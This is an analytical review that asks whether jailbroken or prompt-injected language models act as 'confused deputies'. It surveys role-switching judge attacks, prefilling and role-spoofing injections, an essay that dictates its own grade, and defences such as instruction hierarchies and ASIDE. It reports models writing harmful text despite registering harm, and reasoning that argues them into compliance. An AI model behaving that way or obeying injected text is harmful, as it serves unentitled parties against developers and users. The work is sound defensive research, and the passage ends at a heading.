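Suppose that a deputy may write to a protected location called `record` and the user may not. The user controls `target`, `draft` and `flag`. Consider each of these lines as a separate program that the deputy runs:

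```
write 42 to target
write draft to record
if flag then write 41 to record, else write 42 to record
```

The first line is vulnerable to explicit designation. The user can set `target` to `record`, just as Tymshare's user supplied the name of the billing file. Capabilities prevent this because the user can't obtain a capability for `record` to put in `target`.

In the other two lines, the deputy already has the capability for `record` and writes where its programmer meant it to. The user determines what it writes, either by supplying the value or by controlling the condition, which Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation. By their definition, both lines have a confused deputy attack because `record` can end up with different values depending on the user, who couldn't have written any of them directly. They suggest that the second line could represent SQL injection, in which a visitor's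 text passes through a web server and alters a protected database.

They give another form of implicit designation, in which memory already contains a capability for `record` when the program starts, in the place where the deputy will later read its target. The user doesn't have to supply the capability and only changes the value the deputy writes through it.

The table shows which attacks each of four sets of rules stops. The last two sets use provenance tracking, which records the sources that influenced each value.

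| What the user does | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking of copied data | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the target | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Supplies the value | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Controls a condition | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Exploits a capability already in memory | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

*Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* states without qualification that capabilities avoid the confused deputy problem. That is accurate under Karp's definition, which covers only explicit designation. Someone who accepts that definition could fairly describe the remaining cases as failures to check data. Rajani and colleagues instead define the problem by its harm, which is that someone without authority over a protected location has determined its contents through someone who has that authority. The choice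 between these definitions matters a good deal for language models because their users supply text and seldom name a protected resource.

### The price of a guarantee from capabilities

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent every attack in the small language if neither the initial memory nor the deputy's own code contains a capability for a protected location that the attacker wants to change. Under these restrictions, the deputy never acquires such a capability and so never writes to such a location.

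But a deputy is useful because it can do things that its users can't. Hardy's solution centred on the compiler keeping its capability for the statistics file, which the restrictions would forbid. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

The paper allows one exception, called endorsement. A programmer can mark a command as one that deliberately acts on the attacker's influence, which exempts it from the definition. The paper's example is a compiler that charges by the size of the source file. A customer affects the bill by submitting a longer program, which is what the company wants, so the programmer endorses the command that writes the bill. The command that writes the compiled program to a file of the customer's choosing is not endorsed, so it must still meet the definition.

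Hardy's repaired compiler needs an endorsement too. Its statistics describe the user's program, so the user influences a file they can't write to. The theorem doesn't show whether such an endorsement is wise. If a programmer endorses a command that copies the user's text straight into a protected file, the program still satisfies the definition.

### What provenance tracking adds

Provenance tracking records influence as well as permission. In the small language, every value has a label that gives a lower bound on the authority of the parties who influenced it. If the only levels are low for the user and high for the deputy, a value is labelled low whenever anything low contributes to it. Before an unendorsed command writes to a location, the system checks that the labels are at least as high as the level of the location's owner. The contents of `draft` come from the user and are labelled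 low, so the system stops the deputy from copying them into `record`.

The simpler kind of tracking follows only copied data, which makes it far cheaper to run. It misses the attack through `flag`, because the numbers 41 and 42 are part of the deputy's own code and have high labels. Full tracking also labels the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch that depends on `flag`, this label drops to low and stays there until the branch ends. A write is then allowed only if

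*ℓ*(target) ⊓ *ℓ*(value) ⊓ *pc* ≥ *O*(*r*)

where *ℓ* is a label, *pc* is the label of the current point, *O*(*r*) is the owner of the location, and ⊓ takes the highest level that is no higher than any of the labels it joins. Both branches now fail the check.

Rajani and colleagues prove that, with full tracking, every program in their language is free from unendorsed confused deputy attacks, whatever the starting memory. They describe the result as unconditional, but it applies to a language with no network, clock or concurrent programs.

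Full tracking also blocks harmless programs. In one example, a program with no attacker chooses between two numbers according to a less trusted setting, and the system halts it. Capabilities would have let it finish. But capabilities also raise false alarms. They stop a run in which the attacker merely refers to a protected location, even if the deputy only ever writes the number 1 there and the attacker can't change what is written. Since the system responds to a forbidden write by halting the program, an attacker who can't change a protected file may still be able to prevent anyone from updating it.

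### Following a request through several programs

A request often passes through a chain of programs, each with its own permissions. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, proposes that the authority attached to a request should never grow along the way. If *C*₀ is the authority that the user gives the request and *C*ᵢ is what remains after *i* steps, the rule is *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ. A later program then cannot use a permission absent from *C*₀ for that request, even if the program holds that permission itself. Gallo argues that a capability protects a single step in this way, but the protection lapses if a program keeps the capability and uses it while serving an unrelated request.

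The definition behind this rule is broader than Karp's. For Gallo, a confused deputy occurs when a user who lacks a permission sends a request to a deputy who has it, and the deputy uses the permission as a result. Read literally, this includes the Tymshare compiler's ordinary recording of statistics, which also resulted from a user's request. Gallo's model can avoid the problem because a user's permissions may include operations that the user is allowed to cause but not to perform. Those permissions would have to be quite specific, since permission to cause "an update to the usage statistics" would be safe, but permission to cause "a write to STAT" would let the user send debugging output there again.

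Gallo's *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) extends the rule to steps with several causes, giving each step only the authority that all its causes share. The rule also covers implicit designation, because any target, value or condition the user supplies is a cause of the write. The proof follows almost immediately from the rule, but its assumptions are harder to meet. The system has to record every relevant cause, including those that pass through a database or a timer. Any step that legitimately combines two parties' authority needs explicit approval and falls outside the theorem, much as endorsed commands do for Rajani and colleagues.

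## Does a role-switched model count as a confused deputy?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already applies the idea of a confused deputy to prompt injection. The argument in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* is that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. A role-switching attack needs a different argument, since the attacker may be the only person giving the model instructions. That argument has four premises:

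1. The model holds two permissions from different sources. One is the developer's allowance to handle harmful text when judging (the judging allowance). The other is the narrower allowance that covers what it may write for an ordinary user (the user allowance).
2. The attacker designates what the model is to write.
3. The model writes it under the judging allowance, although only the user allowance applies.
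4. The attacker does not hold the judging allowance.

If all four are true, the model has used one master's authority on behalf of someone entitled only to the other's.

### Is refusal a kind of permission?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* provides the best support for the first premise. It has one rule for classifying harmful text that a user supplies and a stricter one for writing such text unprompted, and a single model has to follow both. In the mailing-list thread *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability* (2019), Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, gives "co-mingled authority problems" as another name for confused deputies, and the name suits such a model quite well.

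But these rules are not permissions in Hardy's sense. Tymshare's operating system compared each request with a rule and gave the same answer every time. A language model has only a learned tendency to refuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the differences between an AI agent and an operating-system deputy, and calls the agent's way of deciding "prompt-conditioned and probabilistic". A model may refuse a request at first and answer it on the fiftieth attempt.

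Alan Karp's distinction between permission and authority helps answer this question. In a thread begun by Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, Karp defines permission as the ability to invoke something, and authority as the effects of invoking it, which depend on how the invoked thing behaves. In his example, a web server has permission to read the file that contains a home page. A visitor doesn't have that permission, but has the authority to see the file's contents because the server sends them to anyone who asks. Similarly, a user has permission to send a model messages, and authority over whatever those messages lead it to write. Refusal training reduces that authority, though unreliably, by changing how the model behaves. But the confused deputy problem is about who is entitled to an effect, and a rule can be the wrong one to apply even if it is also unreliable.

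Under this answer, not every failure to refuse is a confused deputy. Someone who sends the same request 100 times and gets one harmful answer has more authority than the developer intended, but the model has not confused two sources of authority. In the same thread, Miller calls the confused deputy one of many bugs that give someone excess authority.

### Is there a second master?

In most published role-switching attacks, the attacker is also the user. The model can still count as a confused deputy, since in Hardy's original case the user also ran the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) includes this arrangement in its definition for AI agents: the authenticated user who started the task lacks permission for a resource, but the agent has permission and uses the resource for that user. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks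 for everyone's salaries, and an agent with administrative access looks them up.

Whether a role-switched model counts as a confused deputy depends on who gave it the job of judging. A company that deploys a model to score forum posts is clearly a second master, in addition to the user. In a bare chat, the user assigns the judging job and then exploits it. Experiments often resemble the bare chat, because researchers who reach a model through a programming interface can write both the application's instructions and the user's. That leaves the company that trained the model as the only other master, and its rules apply whatever the messages contain.

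The bare chat is also a problem for the fourth premise. OpenAI's exception for classifying and transforming text applies to any user, so an attacker in a bare chat is allowed to ask the model to judge text. The attacker lacks permission to obtain new harmful material, but under the *Model Spec* nobody has that permission, even for research.

### Does the judging allowance cover the writing?

The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the judging allowance, as OpenAI wrote it, does not cover writing new harmful text. A judge that writes such text therefore looks more disobedient than confused, because it is breaking the developer's rule as well as the user's, rather than using the developer's permission for the wrong person.

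I think the third premise survives only if the allowance is wider in practice than on paper.

The licence in the Tymshare case covered more than its purpose required, and the same may be true of what a model learns in training. A developer who trains a model not to refuse when it scores threats and slurs may get one that refuses less whenever a task involves harmful text, including when the model has to write the text itself. The premise is then a claim about the effects of training, which experiments can test.

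There is not much evidence yet. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote harmful data far more often for a real classifier test than for a fabricated one, so the job matters, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined whether a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes instructions to carry out an activity differently from instructions to analyse it. They recorded the output of a few internal components while the model read a "carry out" instruction, then used it to replace those components' output while the model read an "analyse" instruction. The rate of harmful answers fell by 44 to 59 percentage points, as would be expected if the model had a looser rule for analysis. But substitutions between two wordings of the "analyse" instruction also changed the rate, so the components may be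 responding to the wording rather than the kind of job.

### What does the attacker designate?

An attacker who asks a model acting as a judge for an example of the top score on its scale chooses the example's subject and severity, so in a loose sense the attacker designates what the model will write. Karp's definition is stricter. It requires a resource that someone else designates, and the text doesn't exist until the model writes it. In the programming jobs that Wu and colleagues studied, the instruction didn't ask for harmful text, and the model inferred that the job required it.

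One could say that the resource is the knowledge in the model's weights. A developer can't withhold this knowledge the way an operating system withholds a file, because the model needs much of it to judge requests. The model also doesn't reach its knowledge of chemistry through a reference that someone could decline to supply. This is a serious obstacle to Hardy's remedy, but less of one to his diagnosis, which doesn't depend on whether a repair is available. An application can still keep what the model writes from reaching the user, so the second premise is easier to defend if the protected resource is the channel to the user.

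Another reason the formal definition from Rajani and colleagues fits badly is that it concerns what ends up in a protected location, and they deliberately leave reading unrestricted. A user who gets harmful text from a judge has obtained information without altering anything protected. The salary example covers this kind of disclosure, as does Gallo's definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*, which isn't limited to writing.

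### Does the deputy have to be confused?

Some models appear to recognise that they are writing something harmful and continue anyway. Wu and colleagues saw this in one model's reasoning. Pan and colleagues, discussing the same programming tasks, write that the model "is not being deceived or manipulated" because it has correctly worked out what the task requires.

Measurements inside models partly support this. Researchers can compare a model's internal state on harmful and harmless requests and take the average difference as a "direction" that represents harm. They can find a separate direction for refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method and found that two open models registered harm while writing harmful answers, even when they had not registered it in the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an attack that supplies the opening of the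 model's answer. The attack cut a small Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%, while the harm remained easy to detect in the model's internal state.

Reasoning models may be different. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a model's own reasoning sometimes made it register a request as less harmful before it complied. When the researchers replaced the sentence responsible with a newly generated one, the measure of registered harm hardly changed. They had selected the 102 cases because they showed this drop, so we can infer little from them about how common the drop is. But the cases do show that a model can recognise harm at first and register it less strongly by the time it answers.

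None of this settles whether the model is a confused deputy, because the name is misleading. Hardy's compiler had no beliefs that could be mistaken. When Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capabilities rule the problem out, Miller replied that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy".

A confused deputy still differs from one that simply gives in. Another member of the list, Douglas Crockford, imagined a miscreant who asks a deputy for his private key and gets it. Karp answered that this did not meet his definition of a confused deputy. Rajani and colleagues make a similar distinction using endorsement, which exempts a deputy that deliberately acts for the attacker.

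A model that knew a user was not entitled to some text and wrote it anyway would have misplaced priorities and would not be a confused deputy. The measurements don't show this, because they detect whether the model recognizes harm, not whether it recognizes that the user lacks permission. A model that moderates a forum, for example, should recognize harm routinely as part of its legitimate work. Showing that misplaced priorities are the cause would require evidence that the model represents this particular user as lacking permission and proceeds anyway.

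### Five cases

The premises give different results for attacks that may look similar:

| Case | What the requester is not entitled to | Confused deputy? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge asked to illustrate its scale | New harmful text | Probably, if a company deployed the judge; doubtful in a bare chat |
| A real safety engineer who needs test data | Possibly nothing | No, if the engineer is entitled to the data |
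| A translator given harmful text | Nothing, if the model adds nothing | No |
| A fictional persona with no judging | New harmful text | Not on this argument |
| A graded answer that dictates its own grade | Control over the grade | Yes |

The argument was designed for a model that acts as a judge and writes examples to illustrate its scale, but even then, whether the model counts as a confused deputy depends on the deployment. A company that instructs a model to return only scores has made its purpose clear, so a user who extracts examples is using the company's judge for something else. This still assumes that the judging role made the model less likely to refuse.

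The safety engineer may send the same words as an attacker. If the engineer works for the company that runs the judge, and the company wants the test data, then the model is serving the party it should. It may be breaking its maker's rules, but it is not a confused deputy. The cases differ in who is asking, and the model has no good way to find that out. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five chat models, without offering evidence, that the user was one of their developers. All five rejected the claim. Abbas and Xu then invited the models to test the user with questions. Claude declined, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could not prove identity. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 accepted the user as a developer after grading answers that drew on public information.

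Accepting the claim did not seem to give the user any extra access. Qwen and Mistral generated replies stating that the new status changed no permissions, and Llama continued to refuse requests for secrets such as access keys. Abbas and Xu distinguish this from a confused deputy because the mistake occurs before any privileged operation. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral consists only of their descriptions of what they would do. Even so, mistaking who the user is and releasing restricted material are evidently separate events, and an attack may cause one without the other.

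I think the engineer's case is the best reason to consider authority, because a rule based only on content has to treat the engineer and the attacker alike.

Rajani and colleagues exclude results that the attacker could have produced directly. By analogy, this exclusion covers the translation case, since the user already has the text. A user who can't read the original learns something new from the translation, but OpenAI's rule permits that too. If the model adds steps of its own, the case becomes more like the judge case.

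A fictional persona involves no judging allowance, so the first premise fails as stated. A separate allowance for fiction could be added, but if every context that weakens refusal counts as a permission, the argument explains nothing. Role-play is also very effective without any judging. Chowdhury and colleagues tested four open models, which refused between 41% and 99% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10%. The scenario contributed more to this effect than the persona did. Adding a scenario to a prompt that had only task instructions raised harmful answers by 38 percentage points on average, while adding a persona to a prompt that already had both raised them by 12. If the attacks worked by borrowing someone's authority, one would expect the persona to matter more.

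Of the five cases, the graded answer is the clearest example of a confused deputy. Suppose a student's essay includes an instruction to award full marks, and the judge obeys. Only the judge has the right to set the grade, so the student has used the judge's authority to control what goes into a protected record. Rajani and colleagues call this a value attack. The judge doesn't have to write anything harmful, and the school and the student are plainly different masters.

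Their definition needs supplementing even in this case. An essay is supposed to influence its own grade through its quality, so the school would have to endorse the command that records the grade. But that would also let an essay dictate its grade. The school wants the essay's quality to affect the grade, but not any instructions it contains, and the formal language can't express that difference.

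### Why refusal fails

Even when the term applies, calling a model a confused deputy doesn't explain why it wrote the text. The compiler would have opened the billing file every time, whereas a model sometimes still refuses. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models fail to refuse, and any of them could make a model a confused deputy. These explanations differ from the confused deputy account mainly on what would prevent the attack.

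In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two general explanations for why jailbreaks work. The first, competing objectives, is that models are trained both to be helpful and to avoid harm, and the attack makes helpfulness take priority. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's abilities extend to situations its safety training didn't cover, so it can do a task there without applying the refusal it learned elsewhere. A role-switching attack could work through either mechanism. The model may detect the harm but prioritise the job it was given, or its learned refusals may not extend to a harmful example requested for a rating scale.

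#### Refusal that reaches only the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (short pieces of text) of a model's answer. They tested a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

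Later work on reasoning models also suggests that the start of the output matters. *First Token Matters* (2026) finds that refusal strength drops sharply at the first generated token. Pushing one model's internal state towards refusal cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%. Chua and colleagues found that signals of harm and refusal both recovered strongly during two kinds of jailbreak, but too late to change the answer.

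This explanation has some appeal because a judge's answer normally begins with a score or a heading. It predicts that a model would refuse more often if the harmful part had to come first. It explains multi-turn attacks like Bad Likert Judge less well, because each turn starts a new answer and gives the model another chance to refuse.

#### Refusal tied to explicit requests

Models may also learn to refuse harmful goals that are stated but not those they have to infer. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models the same harmful goals in both forms. When the goal was stated, the models avoided fulfilling it in every case with no surrounding text and in 95% of cases when it was surrounded by 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. When they had to infer the goal, they avoided fulfilling it in 55% and 42% of cases, respectively.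 These percentages include incomplete answers as well as refusals, because a judge model counted only the most harmful grade of answer as a failure.

The models had not simply failed to work out the goal. When harmless goals were presented in the same way, the open model GPT-oss-20b inferred them correctly at least 95% of the time. At the longest length and with the hardest inferences, it inferred every harmless goal correctly but avoided only 40% of the harmful ones.

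More reasoning helped. At the longest length, GPT-oss-120b avoided 12% of inferred harmful goals with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. Fu and colleagues also read the smaller model's reasoning. At low effort, it failed to identify the harm in 73% of cases and gave a warning but complied in another 20%. At high effort, these rates fell to 13% and 10%. Most of the low-effort failures therefore look like mismatched generalisation, and a substantial minority look like competing objectives.

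This explanation fits the jobs that Wu and colleagues studied, but it probably doesn't fully explain the results there. GPT-5.2 avoided at least 67% of inferred harmful goals in every condition that Fu and colleagues tested, yet it wrote harmful data in about 88% of trials in the chat version of Wu and colleagues' jobs. The two studies used different requests and evaluators, but the gap is large, and something about the job may account for part of it.

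#### Pressure to finish the task

Pan and colleagues attribute these failures to a strong tendency to complete tasks. They treat this as a form of competing objectives and describe the model, informally, as choosing the answer *y* that maximises

*α* × *H*(*y*) + (1 − *α*) × *S*(*y*)

where *H* measures helpfulness, *S* measures safety and *α* is the weight on helpfulness. When only a harmful answer completes the job and *α* is high, the harmful answer wins. Their defence adds another option, a refusal that counts as carrying out an instruction.

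Permission to fail was an important part of this defence, but it was not always enough. With the full defence, Grok 4.1 Fast produced harmful data in 4% of trials. When Pan and colleagues kept the permission and removed only the fixed refusal that the model was to return, the rate rose to 82%. The change did not affect Kimi K2.5. Grok may have needed a definite alternative to complete, as the theory suggests. Or it may just have been following an instruction to write a refusal, in which case we could learn little from the result about why it wrote harmful data before.

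### An experiment to tell them apart

Each explanation implies a different way to reduce harmful output. An experimenter could take one judging job that leads a model to write restricted text and make these changes separately, keeping everything else the same:

| Explanation | Change that should help most |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Reward the model less for helpfulness relative to safety |
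| Mismatched generalisation | Add judging jobs to its safety training |
| Refusal limited to the first tokens | Make the restricted text come first in the answer |
| Refusal tied to explicit requests | State outright that the job requires restricted text |
| Pressure to finish | Let the model leave the job unfinished |
| Confused deputy | Tell it reliably whether this user may have such text |

The experiment would also need a matched job that involves no judging, which the attack studies lacked. If the model wrote restricted text equally often in the judging job and the matched one, the allowance for judging would probably not be what makes it less likely to refuse, and the third premise would lose most of its support.

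Internal measurements could help separate the first two explanations. If competing objectives are the cause, the model should have an internal signal that the request is harmful but only a weak signal for refusal. If mismatched generalisation is the cause, the harm signal should be missing. Chua and colleagues found both patterns. A persona attack left the harm signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, while an attack that disguised requests as code suppressed both. A third attack, which reworded requests, suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal and still succeeded, so a refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. None of the three attacks involved judging.

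The harm signal also needs checking, because the detector in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* caught 97% of harmful requests phrased like those in its training data but only 49% of unsafe requests phrased differently. So if a detector finds no harm in a judging job, either the model or the detector may have missed it.

The important comparison for the confused deputy account is between users who are entitled to the text and users who are not. If a reliable statement of entitlement led the model to keep helping entitled users and refuse the others, lack of information about authority would be a large part of the problem. If the model refused both groups more often, the statement would only have made it more cautious, which is a common side effect of safety measures. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both did better on inferred goals, but they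 refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

OpenAI's rules don't entitle any user to new harmful text, so the experiment would work better with a harmless substitute, such as invented company records that only some users may see. Researchers could train an open model to discuss the records when judging and to withhold them from everyone else unless told otherwise. A null result would still be hard to interpret, since a model might ignore a statement about entitlement just because it had never learned whose statements to trust.

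## How a model decides whose words carry authority

An operating system keeps a record of whose permissions each program is running with. A language model has only the text it receives, and the marks that identify who wrote each part are in that same text.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes a conversation, software turns the company's instructions, the user's questions, the model's earlier answers and any web pages it has opened into a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a word such as "user" or "tool" gives its role. A web page can contain characters that look like a special token, but the software converts them into ordinary tokens, so the real markers remain distinct.

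This should make the true role easy to find, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. The model only has to look back to the latest special token and read the role word after it, which a two-layer network can do. But training doesn't guarantee that a model learns this rule. In ordinary conversations, user messages sound like users and tool output looks like tool output, so a model that relies on style does as well as one that reads the markers. Their performance differs only when text in one role imitates another.

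A model that always knew the source of a text would still have to decide what to do with it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. The same email can serve as data in one conversation and as an instruction in another, for example if the user has asked the model to do whatever the email requests.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers have mainly responded by ranking the sources of a model's input. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) attributes many attacks to models giving an application's instructions the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. Its hierarchy puts system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added a level for developers between system and user.

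Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let *C*ᵢ be the set that satisfies the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't obey both, so it ignores the user's request.

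Suppose a company tells a judge model to return only scores. If a user asks for a written example, the request conflicts with the company's instruction, which takes priority. But if the company says only that the model should rate texts for harm, a reply with a rating and an example satisfies both instructions, so the hierarchy doesn't rule it out. The hierarchy resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't record what each party is entitled to. A ranking wouldn't have protected Tymshare's billing records either, because the compiler misused the authority of its higher-ranking master.

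Guo and colleagues train models to follow the hierarchy by reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a password secret. Another model writes a lower-ranking message that conflicts with it, tries the message on the model in training, and revises it. A short program then checks the answer and rewards it if it obeys the high-ranking instruction. The researchers avoided using a model as the judge because the model in training might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

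Some training tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. A model trained without these tasks scored 61% for helpfulness on safety-related conversations, compared with 77% for a model trained with them.

### Testing whether models read the tags

A model may obey the wrong party because it mistook who was speaking, or because it identified the speaker correctly but ignored which roles have more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built "role probes" to distinguish these two causes. A role probe is a simple classifier that estimates a token's message role from the model's internal state at that token.

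Ye and colleagues trained the probe on passages of ordinary web text, putting each passage inside five different tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only from how the tags changed the model's internal state. Training on real conversations would not isolate the effect of the tags, because text tagged as reasoning also sounds like reasoning.

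They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The table shows how strongly the probe registered the reasoning in that conversation as the model's own.

| Tags in the conversation | Average score as the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's text scored 3% on this measure and the assistant's answers scored 5%, so the probe could distinguish the roles. When everything was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning scored only 2% as user text. Although the probe was trained only on tags, it was responding to style, and changing the tags made almost no difference.

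The result was similar in 200 real conversations on four open models. Ye and colleagues moved user-written text into tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command that reads like a user's request. The text's "userness", the probe's estimate that it came from the user, was still 76–88%, and its score as tool output never exceeded 20%.

Text registered less strongly as system text the further it was from the start, and adding system tags had no effect. This could be a problem for a judge whose scoring rules come at the end of a long system message.

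These readings also predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues tested an attack that imitates a model's reasoning, and its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when they removed the style but kept the argument. In a separate test of 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, 2% succeeded in the group with the lowest userness and 70% in the group with the highest. The command was the same each time but the surrounding text varied, so some wordings may also have been more persuasive for other reasons.

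The probes show that style and tags affect the same part of the model's internal state, and that style usually has the larger effect there. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model can't distinguish text that sounds like a role from text that has it. That conclusion is slightly stronger than the probes support, because the model may still record the true tag somewhere the probe doesn't detect.

### Different models use different cues

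Style also seems to matter less in some newer models. Edelman and colleagues gave models a conversation and asked who had sent a particular piece of text. The text either had content typical of a different role or was random web text with formatting that imitated a different role. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 was more often fooled by content.

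Imitating both cues was very effective. In one set of agent tasks, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the test instructions when they came from the user and 29.7% when they came from tool output that imitated the user. The user rate is the baseline because some of the instructions were obviously malicious, and a model might refuse them whoever sent them. For Claude Opus 4.8 the rates were 34.8% and 22.0%, so it could still partly distinguish the two sources. Both tests assumed that the application passed tool output to the model unaltered, and filtering out the imitation formatting would presumably help.

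Training a model to resist one cue did little to help it resist the other. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation formatting. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But the first copy's accuracy rose to only 36.2% on a few kinds of imitation formatting and didn't rise at all on Qwen's own format. The second copy was no better at resisting misleading content.

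In a blog post named after the paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Willison (2026) takes the probe results to confirm that models can't separate privileged text from untrusted text. But a two-layer network can follow the correct rule, so it is probably more accurate to say that current training doesn't reliably teach that rule.

### What hierarchy training has achieved

Training on the hierarchy makes models harder to attack. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on their tasks, and its average score on 16 tests of obedience to the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second copy of the model to check the answers reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

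The rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy, which may be the most relevant result for role-switching attacks. A company that deploys a judge could use such a policy to state what the judge may write. A user's request for anything else would then conflict with the policy, and the model has learned to resolve such conflicts.

After the training, the model's answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score on conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve from 86%. Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version, and the attacker kept finding more successful attacks as its own training continued.

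It is unclear how much of the gain comes from recognising sources rather than attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mainly on memorising attacks. The improvement on kinds of attack left out of training is evidence against simple memorisation, but a model could have learned general signs of an attack without learning to read the tags.

Other models may identify a conflict and still side with the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, some the user, and for others the message role made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but which message it would follow could be predicted from its internal state. Adjusting that state raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. This part of the study covered only four conflicts, all about things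 like formatting and style, so the adjustment may not work for safety rules.

Adding more levels to the hierarchy would not tell a model which task it is doing, because each level identifies only a source of text. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models usually learn fewer than five levels because developers fix the role labels during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five, with separate levels for the platform's rules and each user's settings.

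### Marking the source of every token

Another approach is to encode the source of each token in the model's input. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally, the word "delete" has the same embedding in a user's instruction as in a document, and the model has to infer the source from context.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give the two cases different embeddings. Instruction tokens keep the usual numbers. For data tokens, the software groups the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that

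(*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).

The rotation marks every data token, preserves the relationships between words, and adds no weights. The application selects which tokens to rotate, so wording a document like an instruction can't change its marking.

Zverev and colleagues trained six open models this way on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the unrelated instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the same models trained with special tokens marking the two parts.

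The effect on attacks was more mixed. For instructions hidden in data, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark but only from 45% to 36% on another. When the user was the attacker, the rate fell by about nine percentage points on two benchmarks and by little or nothing on two more. The rotation seems to cause the improvement, because one model followed injected text nearly twice as often when the text was given the embeddings of an instruction.

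How the software marks the tokens also matters. An earlier design, which adds a learned set of numbers to each data token instead of rotating it, did not consistently improve separation in these tests. The mark was clear at first but faded in later layers of the network. Edelman and colleagues list other designs that skip position numbers between messages or process each role in a separate stream, but the papers proposing them did not test them against imitation formatting. More recently, *Heads of Security* (2026) proposes learned gates on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and *Semantic Overlays* (2026) proposes annotations that are not tokens.

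*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares architectural separation with a hardware protection that stops a processor from running anything in memory marked as data. ASIDE offers a weaker guarantee because it gives the model better information and relies on the model to act on it. ASIDE resembles the labels in provenance tracking, but without the check that blocks a forbidden write.

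Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges in which the instruction and data were clearly defined. The Bad Likert Judge attack takes at least two turns, and its instructions come from the user, so there may be nothing to mark as data.

### Recognising harm and refusing

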